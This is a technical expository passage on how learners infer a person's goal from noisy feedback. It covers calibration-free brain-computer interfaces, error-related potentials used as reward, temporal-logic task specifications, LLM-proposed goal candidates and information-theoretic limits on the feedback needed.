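### A score for consistency

Real brain signals overlap much more than the numbers in the table do. Grizou and colleagues describe each signal by 34 numbers, taken from two electrodes between 200 and 700 milliseconds after the move. For each goal, the learner builds a decoder by fitting one bell-shaped distribution to the signals labelled "correct" and another to those labelled "incorrect".

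Each signal contains so many numbers, and there are so few signals, that a decoder can fit the data it was trained on well under almost any labelling. The learner therefore hides one signal at a time, fits the decoder to the rest, and checks how well the decoder predicts the hidden one. Suppose it hides the 8 in the corridor. If the goal is cell 4, the remaining "correct" signals are 9 and 7, so an 8 is unsurprising, but if the goal is cell 5, the only remaining "correct" signal is 2, and an 8 fits badly.

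Multiplying these predictions over the whole history D gives the pseudo-likelihood of a goal g:

P(D | g) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σ_c Σ_l p(eᵢ | c) · p(c | l) · p(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, g).

Here eᵢ is the signal after move i, and l and c each run over "correct" and "incorrect". The last factor is the probability that the person judged the move as l if the goal is g. It is 0.9 for the label that fits the goal and 0.1 for the other, which allows for human error as the known-signal update does. The middle factor measures how often the decoder recovers the label l as c. The first factor is the probability of the signal under label c. Its distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution because the learner has only estimates of the clouds.

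The middle factor penalises goals whose labels are hard to learn. Suppose the true goal's decoder recovers its labels 80% of the time and a wrong goal's decoder 55%. After a move that both goals mark as correct, the true goal's decoder gives the "correct" cloud a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the wrong goal's decoder gives it 0.54, close to the 0.5 of a random guess.

The product is a pseudo-likelihood because each factor comes from a slightly different decoder. Grizou and colleagues chose it after a more direct calculation, which averages over all possible decoders, failed to find the right goal when the signals overlapped.

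To decide when it has found the goal, the learner compares each candidate with its closest rival:

W_g = min over h ≠ g of P(D | g) / (P(D | g) + P(D | h)).

It accepts g once W_g exceeds 0.9, so g must be more than nine times as likely as any other single goal. This is a weaker test than requiring a belief of 0.9 in g. If all 24 rivals were one ninth as likely as g, W_g would be 0.9 but the belief in g would be only 0.27. To guarantee a belief of 0.9, g would have to be 216 times as likely as each rival. Usually most rivals are much less likely than one ninth of g, so the difference is smaller in practice.

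### Two readings of a T-shaped world

A learner that knows what the signals mean should make moves on which the candidate goals disagree. Grizou and colleagues use a small world to show why this can fail when the meaning is unknown. Seven cells form a T, with one possible goal at the left end of the top bar and another at the right end. The cursor can move up, down, left and right. Suppose the true goal is on the left, and write A for the kind of signal that follows a correct move and B for the other kind:

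| Move | Signal | If the goal is on the left | If the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | A | correct | incorrect |
| Right along the bar | B | incorrect | correct |
| Up the trunk | A | correct | correct |
| Down the trunk | B | incorrect | incorrect |

If the cursor only moves left and right along the bar, the learner can read the signals in two ways. Either the goal is on the left and A means "correct", or the goal is on the right and A means "incorrect". Both readings fit the signals equally well, so the learner can't tell which is true, however many more moves the cursor makes along the bar.

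Moving only up and down the trunk has the opposite result. Going up leads toward both goals, so A must mean "correct" and B "incorrect". The learner now knows what the signals mean but has learned nothing about the goal.

All four moves together show that the goal is on the left, because only that location gives A the same meaning throughout. If the goal were on the right, A would have to mean "correct" after an upward move and "incorrect" after a move to the left.

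Some pairs of goals cannot be told apart this way. In a corridor where the cursor can only step left or right, every step would get opposite labels depending on which end is the goal. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, recommends adding a stop action that is correct only at the goal. Stopping in the middle is then wrong whichever end is the goal, so the resulting signals must mean "wrong". Opposite corners of the five-by-five grid have the same problem for every move between cells, and the cursor's "no move" action solves it in the same way.

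### Planning for two kinds of uncertainty

The learner needs a rule that sends the cursor to the trunk when the meaning is unclear and to the bar when the goal is unclear. Grizou and colleagues base it on the signal that each goal predicts. For a possible move, the learner takes a past signal e and calculates how likely it would be after that move under each goal g, using that goal's own decoder. Call this J_g(s, a, e). The uncertainty of the move is

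U(s, a) = average over past signals e of the variance of J_g(s, a, e) across goals,

where the variance gives more weight to goals with a higher W. The learner uses 20 randomly chosen past signals.

Suppose the T has only two possible signals, A and B, the two goals have equal weights, and each decoder gives the expected signal a probability of 0.8. After moves along the bar alone, the two goals have opposite decoders. Another step to the left would be correct under the left goal and incorrect under the right goal, so the expected signal is A under both. The probability of A is then the same for both goals, its variance is zero, and the move can't help tell them apart. A step down the trunk would be incorrect under both goals, so the expected signal is B under the left goal and A under the right goal. The probabilities of A are 0.2 and 0.8, and their variance is 0.09.

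If the cursor has moved only in the trunk, the decoders agree, so a step down is useless and a step to the left has a variance of 0.09. The rule therefore selects steps that provide whichever kind of evidence is missing. A rule based only on disagreement over labels would keep choosing the bar.

The learner treats U as a temporary reward and plans ahead to collect it, so it may cross several uninformative cells to reach a useful one. Once a goal passes the threshold, the learner ignores U and goes to that goal. If the meaning of the signals is already known, U depends only on uncertainty about the task.

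### A solved goal helps with the next

Once the learner has identified the first goal, it can label every past signal to fit that goal. All 25 candidates then start the next task with the same labelled signals, much as if there had been a calibration session. In one simulated run with 80% signal accuracy, the learner identified the first goal at step 85 and the second at step 134, 49 steps later.

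If the learner gets the first goal wrong, some labels in this shared record will be wrong. If it mistakes a neighbouring cell for the true goal, 93 of the 105 cell-action pairs still have the right label. Choosing a more distant cell produces more wrong labels.

The researchers had first used this approach with speech. Grizou's *An intriguing AI paradigm* summarises their 2013 work, in which a robot had to find out which arrangement of cubes a person wanted. The person judged its actions aloud and could use any words, such as "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect. Unlike the 2011 system by Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, the robot needed no known signals to start. The researchers tested it in simulation with recorded words and a model of the robot's task. The simulated robot learned the task and the meanings of the words together, and then learned a second task much faster.

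Grizou points out that measuring consistency also avoids searching every combination of task and vocabulary. The learner needs only one decoder per task, which it gets from that task's labels. It still needs a finite list of tasks, and the researchers suggest combining particle filters with regularisation to address this limit.

The words could also be instructions such as "left" or "up". With more possible meanings, the learner needs more examples of each, so Grizou and colleagues recommend using only a few meanings for brain signals.

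### What the simulations found

Grizou and colleagues first tested the learner with artificial signals drawn from two Gaussian distributions. They varied the overlap between the distributions and described each signal by 2, 5, 10 or 30 numbers. The measure of signal quality was the accuracy that an ordinary calibrated decoder would reach on the same data. They ran each setting 100 times, with a limit of 500 steps per run.

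The comparison of planning rules used signals of 30 numbers each. Planning for both task and signal uncertainty identified the first goal faster than planning for task uncertainty alone. Greedy play, which always takes the best action for the goal that currently seems most likely, rarely distinguished the goals. One reason is that every greedy move counts as "correct" for that goal, so the learner collects few signals that it could label "incorrect".

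Random moves did surprisingly well. The researchers explain that on an open grid such moves happen to collect both kinds of evidence, and they expect planning to help more in a complex maze. In their earlier tests with recorded brain signals, greedy play never identified a goal within 400 steps, but mixing it half and half with random moves worked much better. The planning rule is therefore useful on this grid, but the results don't show that a learner needs such an elaborate rule.

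Signal quality mattered much more than the amount of data in each signal. When accuracy was above 90%, the learner completed an average of more than 30 tasks in 500 steps. When accuracy was between 50% and 60%, it couldn't identify even the first task.

This failure would be hard to avoid even with a known decoder. If the decoder is right with probability q, a signal that separates two goals changes their log odds by (2q − 1) · ln(q/(1 − q)) on average. At q = 0.55 this is 0.02, so it takes about 110 such signals to go from even odds to nine to one. Since neighbouring goals differ in only 12 of 105 combinations, a learner that sampled combinations at random would need nearly 1,000 steps, compared with about 11 steps at q = 0.9.

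The paper claims that the first task the learner identified was always the correct one, but it reports nine exceptions among the runs with artificial data. Five occurred at signal accuracies of 70% to 80% and four at 80% to 90%. None occurred with the worst signals, because the learner never reached the threshold for choosing a goal.

The researchers then used recordings of real brain signals to compare their method with systems calibrated for 200, 300 or 400 steps. The new method made no mistakes in identifying the first goal. The calibrated systems identified it correctly in 23% to 50% of runs with the poorest signals and in 73% to 76% with the best. In a session of 500 steps, the system calibrated for 200 steps identified about as many goals correctly as the new method, but it also got many wrong. Longer calibrations produced better decoders but left less of the session for using them.

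The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because the calibrated systems kept the same decoder for the rest of the session while the new method improved its decoders after every step. A calibrated system that also kept learning might have made fewer mistakes.

### People in control of the cursor

Recorded signals can't show how people react to a cursor that is still learning what their signals mean. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* reports a live test with four people, each of whom guided the cursor to five goals in separate runs. The learner identified each of the 20 goals within 200 steps, with an average of 85. This version measured the overlap between the two clouds directly and required a probability of 0.99. The researchers later replaced it because its estimates could be overconfident.

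Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tested the newer method with eight people in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*. The cursor acted every 3 to 3.5 seconds and could indicate that it had reached the goal. Each person watched 500 actions, which took about 50 minutes with breaks. Whenever the cursor reached a target, the experimenters moved the goal.

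The experiment gave the learner one piece of prior knowledge about error signals, which is that brain signals have more power on average after errors than after correct actions. The learner multiplied each goal's score by the power of its "incorrect" signals divided by the power of its "correct" ones. This helps it choose between mirror-image readings. If the true ratio is 1.2, the correct reading's score is multiplied by 1.2 and its mirror image's score is divided by 1.2, so the correct reading gains a relative factor of 1.44. A decision requires a factor of nine, so most of the evidence still has to come from consistency.

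On average, people needed 165 steps to reach the first target and 60 for each later one. To see what calibration would have done, the researchers replayed each person's signals in a simulation. They set the length of the calibration at the point where that person's decoder stopped improving:

| Average per person | Live, no calibration | Simulated, with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration steps | 0 | 202 |
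| Steps to first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets in 500 steps | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets in 500 steps | 1.50 | 0.10 |

The live system reached more correct targets because it didn't use 202 steps for calibration. After calibration, the simulated system reached a correct target about every 75 steps, close to the live system's average of one every 73 steps over the whole session.

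It also made more mistakes. Across all eight people, 12 of the 67 targets it reached were wrong (18%), compared with about 2.5% in the simulation. In the earlier comparison, the calibrated systems made more mistakes, but every calibration there had a fixed length, while here calibration lasted until the decoder stopped improving. For a person steering a wheelchair, for instance, a wrong destination could be far worse than a longer wait.

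Iturrate and colleagues suggest several reasons for the wrong targets. The first decoders are unstable, and the system has more chances to fail because it reaches more targets. People may also get confused when the cursor moves to test a signal instead of approaching the goal. The study did not separate these causes.

Results varied widely between people. One person reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another reached two of each. The learner still gave the right label to more than 90% of each person's signals, although a calibrated decoder averaged only 68% accuracy on the signals. It can do this because it labels each signal using the inferred goal, without having to read that signal correctly. For five people, decoders trained on these labels were about as accurate as decoders trained on the true ones. For the other three, accuracy fell by 8.41% on average, and the researchers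 think a short calibration might have helped them.

The method assumes that the goal and the meaning of the signals stay fixed while the learner works. Iturrate and colleagues warn that changing the target partway could greatly delay a decision and corrupt the labels. The signals may also change, since the cursor's behaviour affects how often people see errors. In this experiment, the share of errors ranged from 80% to below 10%. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, say that researchers still understand little about how outside factors affect the detection of these signals.

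*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* tested one kind of signal change by switching between recordings from two different tasks. The learner kept only its latest 250 labelled signals, so old ones gradually dropped out. It recovered if the old decoder was still more than 70% accurate on the new signals. After a larger change, starting again might be better.

### Brain signals as reward

Other researchers kept the calibration and tried harder tasks. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues used people's judgements to teach three different neuroprostheses to reach several targets after a short training period.

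In recent work with robots, the signal usually becomes part of the reward. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down without hitting nearby objects. A neural network estimates the probability p that the person has perceived an error, and the arm receives a reward of 1 − p, along with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

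By the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded with the success and collision rewards alone, and succeeded in 54% of attempts when the researchers added detailed hand-designed rewards. The brain signals came from existing recordings of 12 people, so no one was reacting to this arm's movements. Noisy feedback of this kind can therefore support learning, but the experiment did not test how people would respond to the robot as it learned.

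Kim and colleagues' learner adjusts a policy directly instead of keeping a set of candidate goals, so it can learn preferences that are hard to list, such as how much space to leave around an obstacle. It also needs far more experience. Training took 150,000 time steps, and judging each one at the pace of the cursor experiment would take a person at least 125 hours.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also turns the signals into extra reward, here for a seven-joint robot arm that has to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster than with a sparse reward alone, though its final success depended on how much weight the signals received. This method, too, searches for a policy rather than for the correct goal from a list.

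These systems still need labelled signals. Kim and colleagues reduce the burden on a new user by training the decoder on recordings from other people. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems because they must be calibrated for each user, which limits their practical use. Grizou and colleagues tackled the same problem, but their solution needs a list of candidate goals, without which the learner has no alternative sets of labels to compare.

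A system can also keep the candidates and learn what the signals mean beforehand. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, whose learner ranks events by reward, does this with facial expressions. People were paid in proportion to an agent's earnings, so that their reactions would reflect a known reward function. A neural network trained on those reactions was then used to update the learner's belief over possible reward functions while a person watched the agent.

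## Goals that are sequences of steps

In every candidate task so far, the current state determined the correct action. In "fetch the cup, then go to the door", the correct action can also depend on where the learner has already been. Suppose the cup is in cell 5 of the corridor, the door is in cell 1, and the state records only which cell the learner is in. In cell 3, the learner should step right if it has not yet been to the cup and left if it has. No reward function on the five cells can express this, because any such function gives each cell one fixed set of best actions. Right and left could tie in cell 3, but then the learner would lose nothing by turning back before it reached the cup.

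Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, point out that with m actions and n states, such rewards can produce at most mⁿ different behaviours. That is 243 in the corridor, whereas the number of tasks made up of ordered steps is unlimited.

### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such tasks. It starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the learner is at the cup". F p means that p is true now or at some later step, and G p means that p is true at every step. p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen eventually. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", these operators combine into tasks:

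| Formula | Task |
|---|---|
| F(cup ∧ F door) | Go to the cup, and after that to the door |
| ¬door U cup | Go to the cup, and stay away from the door until then |
| G ¬chair | Never touch the chair |

The first formula allows the learner to pass the door on its way to the cup, but joining it to the second with ∧ rules that out.

### A memory of progress

To carry out F(cup ∧ F door), the learner has to remember only whether it has been to the cup. Adding this fact to the state turns the five cells into ten states. The reward is 1 for entering cell 1 after visiting the cup and 0 for everything else. This sparse reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and move, so value iteration works as before. With γ = 0.9, cell 3 has value 0.59 before the learner has been to the cup, when the reward is six steps away, and 0.9 afterwards, when it is two steps away. The best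 action in cell 3 is to move right until the learner has been to the cup, and left afterwards.

A program can build this memory from the formula. After each step, it rewrites the formula to state what the learner still has to do, and the rewritten formula is the learner's memory. When the learner reaches the cup, F(cup ∧ F door) becomes F door, and when it then reaches the door, F door becomes "true". *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses the general form of this device, a reward machine, which has a finite set of memory states, a rule for how the propositions change the memory, and a rule for the reward at each step.

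In the first section, a person wanted the learner to touch cell 5 and go back to cell 1. The learner stepped right twice and left twice, and it learned nothing from the four "correct" signals it received. If the candidate goals are instead all 20 ordered pairs of different cells, and staying put is the right action once the task is complete, only three pairs fit all four signals. These pairs start with cell 5 and end with cell 1, 2 or 3. Feedback on two more steps to the left would distinguish them.

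A 100-by-100 grid has about 100 million ordered pairs of cells, each a possible two-step goal, and each further step in the sequence multiplies that number by nearly 10,000. A learner therefore needs some way to restrict the formulas it considers.

### Demonstrations and verdicts on whole runs

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, taught a robot by showing it a task and then judging its attempts. Every candidate task is a formula with three kinds of clause, joined by "and":

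- things that must always hold, such as G ¬fork, "never place the fork";
- things that must happen at some point, such as F bowl;
- orderings, such as ¬bowl U plate, "no bowl until the plate is on the table".

The prior gives probability only to formulas of this form. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), from the same line of research, describes these formulas as a small but relevant part of LTL. Patrolling between two places forever, for example, doesn't fit the template. Five objects that can each be required, optional or forbidden still give 243 combinations before counting orderings, so the researchers use MCMC to approximate the belief.

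The feedback model favours demanding formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of satisfied and violated clauses, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. If all combinations are equally likely by chance, a run that satisfies a long formula is a bigger coincidence than one that satisfies a short formula. The weights are therefore:

| Verdict on the run | The run satisfies the formula | The run violates the formula |
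|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2^N | ε |
| Unacceptable | ε | 2^N / (2^N − 1) |

Here ε is a small positive number. Every demonstration counts as an acceptable run.

Shah and colleagues illustrate their method with two candidate formulas. The strict one requires that the fork is never placed, that the bowl is placed at some point, and that the bowl is not placed before the plate. The loose one has only the first two requirements. Suppose the formulas are equally likely at first, and the person twice demonstrates placing the plate and then the bowl. Both formulas fit, but each demonstration has a weight of 8 under the strict formula and 4 under the loose one. The learner's belief in the strict formula therefore rises to 0.667 after the first demonstration and 0.8 after the second. If the person just happened to place the plate first, more such demonstrations would make the learner more confident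 in the wrong formula.

### Choosing the most uncertain run

The robot avoids this by trying something the person has not shown it. The probability that a run is acceptable is the robot's total belief in the formulas the run satisfies, and the robot chooses a run for which this probability is as close as possible to 0.5. The probability is 1 for placing the plate and then the bowl, which is acceptable under both candidate formulas, and 0 for placing the fork, which is unacceptable under both. Placing only the bowl satisfies only the loose formula, so its probability is 0.2. The robot therefore places only the bowl and asks the person whether that was acceptable.

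Suppose ε is 0.01. If the person accepts the run, the strict formula has a weight of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and the loose one 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the belief in the loose formula rises from 0.2 to 0.99. If the person rejects the run, the belief in the strict formula rises to 0.998. One verdict is therefore enough to decide between the formulas, whereas more demonstrations of plate and bowl would have favored the wrong one or left the question open.

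To find the run, the robot tracks what remains of every candidate formula at once. A possible ending gets +1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it violates, weighted by the belief in that formula. The sum is R, and the probability that the run is acceptable is (1 + R)/2. The most uncertain ending is therefore the one with R closest to zero. For the bowl alone, R is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which gives 0.2 as before. The robot then plans with a new reward of 1 for the most uncertain ending, 0 along the way to it and −1 elsewhere. When nobody is available to judge, it maximises R instead, so it satisfies as many of the likely formulas as it can.

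### The simulations and the dinner table

Shah and colleagues first tested this in simulated worlds with up to five places to visit and five threats. The learner saw two demonstrations and then asked for one to six verdicts. For each number of verdicts, they ran 200 trials, each with a different formula. They compared the active learner with one that made random runs and one that received only demonstrations. The total number of runs was the same for all three.

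They measured similarity by dividing the number of clauses two formulas share by the number of clauses that appear in either. The strict and loose table formulas, for example, have a similarity of 2/3. The active learner's belief was closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of runs. The learner that saw only demonstrations ended up about as certain as the active one but was wrong more often. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated demonstrations led it to formulas with too many constraints, as in the plate and bowl example.

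They then asked 27 people to teach a robot arm to set a table, 15 in person and 12 remotely because of the pandemic. In the first task, the robot had to place five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In the second, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl. It could also place the knife and fork, but had to leave out the small plate. Each person gave two demonstrations and three judgments, then watched three test runs.

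The robot never set the table incorrectly in a test run, but its beliefs were less accurate. Their median similarity to the true formula was 0.87 for the first task and 0.78 for the second. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of 21 people in the first task but only two of six in the second. The robot can succeed with the wrong formula because a plan that obeys an unnecessary rule is still acceptable. It would do worse if the unnecessary rule became impossible to follow, for instance if the plate was missing and the person only needed the bowl. The study had no comparison group, so the evidence that choosing the runs helps comes from the simulations.

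Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, also ask for verdicts on whole runs, but their learner lists every formula up to a size limit. It starts with one of the smallest formulas that fit all the verdicts so far, picks a second formula, and looks for a run that satisfies only one of the two. Either verdict on that run eliminates one of them, along with every other formula that doesn't fit the verdict. If no such run exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the learner drops the second without asking for a verdict.

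When it compared all rival formulas, this learner identified all 36 test formulas from lists of up to 5.1 million candidates. In addition to ten initial runs, it needed an average of 6.2 verdicts when it could make up any sequence of events and 2.5 when the runs had to be possible in a given environment. But the teacher was a program that never made mistakes, and the size limit was only one above the true formula's size. A single mistaken verdict would permanently remove the true formula, as it would in the corridor when ε = 0.

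### A series of lessons

Dog trainers teach a complicated trick in parts. Wang and colleagues at Brown University applied this idea to a robot in a five-by-five grid with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. The robot had an accurate model of how its world worked, and the trainer said "good" or "bad" after every move.

The robot builds its candidate tasks from templates. One template turns a known formula X into F X, another turns it into G X, and a third turns X and Y into X U Y. With four objects, these three templates alone produce 4 + 4 + 12 = 20 candidates. The trainer teaches one of the candidates, the robot adds it to the formulas it knows, and the templates then produce the candidates for the next lesson. Patrolling between the table and the fridge takes four lessons:

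1. F table: go to the table.
2. F fridge: go to the fridge.
3. F(table ∧ F fridge): go to the table and then the fridge.
4. G F(table ∧ F fridge): keep doing so forever.

The fourth formula is only one template away from the third, so the robot never has to search through all formulas of that length. It keeps at most two formulas from each lesson, which stops the list from growing too large. Without the trainer's choice of lessons, the robot would need a very large number of comments to get the same information. Wang and colleagues prove that their templates can build any formula in which every proposition lies inside at least one F, G or U. The other formulas include claims about the first moment, which the robot can violate before it has done anything for the trainer to judge.

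Within a lesson, the robot gives a formula a strike whenever a comment contradicts it, and favours the formulas with the fewest strikes. If all candidates start equally likely and the error rate is constant, these are also the most probable under Bayes' rule, because each strike divides a formula's odds by the same factor. However, the robot cannot get a probability from strikes alone. For its next move, it picks an action that is best under as close to half of the current favourites as possible. If several favourites remain when the trainer wants to stop, the robot starts again from another cell.

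Their proof that a lesson succeeds uses a simpler procedure that tests one formula at a time. If the trainer makes at most n mistakes and any two formulas differ somewhere on a run of m steps, the robot repeats the run 2n + 1 times for each formula. A wrong formula then collects at least n + 1 strikes, more than the trainer's mistakes could cause. With 20 candidates, runs of ten steps and at most two mistakes, the procedure takes up to 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 moves. The proof holds for error rates below 1/(2m), or 5% here.

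### What people managed to teach

Real trainers made far more mistakes than that. In the study of complex tasks, 4,739 of 14,505 comments (32.7%) were wrong according to the researchers' formulas. The robot could still learn because its actual procedure uses each comment to judge many formulas at once.

In simulations, both with this error rate and with perfect feedback, the new method needed far less feedback than TAMER and COACH on four simple tasks. Wang and colleagues gave TAMER and COACH a memory of the order in which the robot visited the objects. If that memory holds only first visits, there are 65 possible orders and 1,625 states, while "table, then fridge" needs only a few memory states. The new method also learned all five complex tasks, and TAMER and COACH learned none. However, it also had a list of candidate formulas and a trainer who broke each task into lessons, and this comparison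 doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

In the first user study, 20 Mechanical Turk workers taught the four simple tasks. Most succeeded, except with G fridge, which means "start at the fridge and stay there". If the robot starts anywhere else, it breaks this formula whatever it does next. Some people praised the robot for approaching the fridge anyway, which misled it. Workers who taught at least three of the tasks picked up and moved the robot 21 times on average, while the others did so nine times. New starting cells let the robot make moves that were right under some formulas and wrong under others, so the researchers made it change cells by itself in the second study.

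In that study, 20 people each divided three complex tasks into their own lessons. More than 60% succeeded on each of the five tasks, although only 63.4% of their plans contained all the lessons the templates required. In 25 of 59 attempts, the robot learned the final task better than at least one of the lessons leading up to it, so a bad lesson does not always prevent success.

Learning counted as successful if the similarity was at least 0.9, where similarity is the share of the robot's moves that an ideal trainer would approve. This threshold can hide an important failure. "Go to the charger" has a similarity of 0.98 to "go to the charger without touching the table first", because the best moves are nearly always the same, so a robot that had learned nothing about the table would count as a success. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through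 Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) went on to let people give feedback in their own words, which a neural network translates into formulas.

### A language model that proposes the goals

Templates can only produce candidates that their designer thought of. In some recent systems, a large language model (LLM) writes the candidates instead. *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, has an LLM turn a written task description into a reward machine. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM suggest and remove goals during a conversation. Each goal gives a reward of 1 in a particular set of states and 0 in all others. The LLM compares pairs of candidates to decide which fits the conversation better, and each candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper doesn't claim that the scores converge to the right goal.

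Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, combine an LLM with a particle filter. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot tries to work out what the person wants and help. It works as follows:

1. The LLM receives a description of the scene and a list of the goals already completed or rejected. Many parallel calls each suggest goals in a fixed form, such as Open(Oven).
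2. The system groups suggestions that mean the same thing. If n suggestions include f that occur only once, it estimates that a new suggestion would already be on the list with probability 1 − f/n. It stops at 0.95 and discards the goals that occur only once.
3. Each remaining goal becomes a particle, with a starting weight equal to its share of the remaining suggestions.
4. For each goal, the robot computes the motion it would make to help. It multiplies the goal's weight by exp(β(c + 1)), where c measures how well the joystick movement matches that motion. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
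5. Once a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot starts to help, but its motion makes up only 10% of the combined movement.

Suppose 20 of 40 suggestions are to open the oven, 12 to pick up the sponge and 6 to pour coffee, and the other 2 occur once each. The estimated coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, so the system stops collecting suggestions. The starting weights are 20/38 = 0.526 for the oven, 0.316 for the sponge and 0.158 for the coffee. The person then steers straight towards the sponge, at a right angle to the oven and away from the coffee. With β = 1, the sponge's weight rises to 0.595 after one update and 0.810 after two, and the robot begins to help.

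The joystick movement is a sample of what the person wants the arm to do, rather than an evaluation of what the robot did. The same loop would also work with evaluative feedback if a designer replaced the factor in step 4 with the 1 − ε and ε used for the corridor.

Twelve people tested the system on household tasks in three scenes. In the two scenes for which the robot already had suitable skills, they succeeded more often and finished sooner with this system than with two other assistance systems. In the third, where the robot had to build its skills from their corrections, everyone succeeded by the third attempt. Success rates and total times were similar to those for steering without help, but people spent less of that time on the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. These results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the LLM's choice of goals contributed.

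### When the right goal is not among the proposals

The coverage estimate of 0.95 refers to what the LLM would suggest next, and does not measure how often people want something the LLM would never suggest. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), LLMs had to name the goals that a person had but a robot did not know about. The strongest model found 75% of these hidden goals in one domain, and the weakest found 30% in another.

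As a partial safeguard, Fu and colleagues' robot chooses no candidate goal and leaves the person in control if the joystick movement points away from the motion for every candidate. The LLM is then told that these goals were wrong and suggests new ones. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) similarly adds new LLM suggestions to the particles consistent with the evidence so far.

The safeguard only works if steering towards the missing goal looks different from steering towards any of the others. If the person wants a cup that stands next to the sponge, their steering fits "pick up the sponge" almost perfectly, and the robot will help with the wrong goal. The damage is small here because the person can always overrule the robot, but a learner that acted alone after reaching a threshold would pick up the sponge.

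If the LLM has already seen the feedback, its new suggestions need the same correction that particles need when some areas are sampled more often than others. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) divides each candidate's weight by the probability that the LLM would propose it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) also approximates the belief with a weighted sample of programs from an LLM, but its guarantees apply only to the exact belief.

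Informed guesses are safer when they are used to order the candidate formulas without ruling any out. Roy and Huang tested this with hints such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which an LLM could translate into formulas. When the learner used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, false hints never stopped it from finding the true formula. When it used them to restrict the search, a false hint could leave it with a wrong formula that fitted every verdict so far.

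## How much feedback is needed as the state space grows

Without a reliable hint to rule out some states, any state could be the goal, so the number of candidate goals grows with the state space. A 100-by-100 grid has 400 times as many cells as a 5-by-5 grid. The learner may need less than three times as many answers on the larger grid, or more than 400 times as many, depending on what it can ask and how far it has to travel to get an answer.

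### The information floor

Picking one of n equally likely goals takes log₂ n bits of information, which is 4.64 bits for 25 goals and 13.29 bits for 10,000. The learner gets one bit from a yes-or-no answer that is always right and equally likely to be yes or no.

An answer that may be wrong carries less. If the person errs with probability ε, one yes-or-no answer carries at most

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

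bits. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.531. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per answer gives an information floor of about 9 answers for 25 goals and 25 for 10,000. However well the learner chooses its questions, it can't do better than this on average. Each tenfold increase in the number of goals adds 6.3 answers to the floor.

The floor drops slightly, to about 8 and 23 answers, if a 5% risk of choosing the wrong goal is acceptable. A single run can also need fewer answers than the average. In the five-cell corridor, the floor is 4.4 answers, or 3.6 with a 5% risk, and the learner stopped after four signals, all of them correct.

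An answer carries the full 0.531 bits only if the learner considers "yes" and "no" equally likely beforehand. The corridor learner's first step was right for two of the five goals, and the comment on it carried 0.51 bits on average. Its third step was right for four of the five, and the fifth was already unlikely, so the comment on that step carried only 0.17 bits.

The error rate can matter more than the number of goals:

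| Error rate | Bits per answer | Floor for 25 goals | Floor for 10,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 8.7 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 16.7 | 47.8 |
| 32.7% | 0.088 | 52.7 | 150.7 |

The last row uses the error rate that Wang and colleagues measured when people taught a robot complex tasks. Raising the error rate from 10% to 32.7% multiplies the lower bound on feedback by six, while increasing the number of goals from 25 to 10,000 multiplies it by less than three.

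Prior knowledge also reduces the minimum amount of feedback needed. A typed command that correctly narrows 10,000 cells to 500 supplies 4.3 bits, which saves about eight answers at a 10% error rate.

If k states carry equal rewards, the learner has to identify the right set among "n choose k" possibilities. With 10,000 states and 10% of answers wrong, it needs at least 25 answers for one rewarded state, 48 for two and 70 for three. The number of bits needed to identify the set lies between k log₂(n/k) and k log₂(n/k) + 1.44k, so for a fixed k it grows only with the logarithm of n. Allowing each reward to be either small or large adds one bit per rewarded state, or about two answers.

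This slow growth depends on the reward being sparse. If any subset of the n cells could carry rewards, there would be 2ⁿ candidates and the learner would need n bits. For 10,000 cells, it would then need at least about 18,800 answers.

### Is this the goal?

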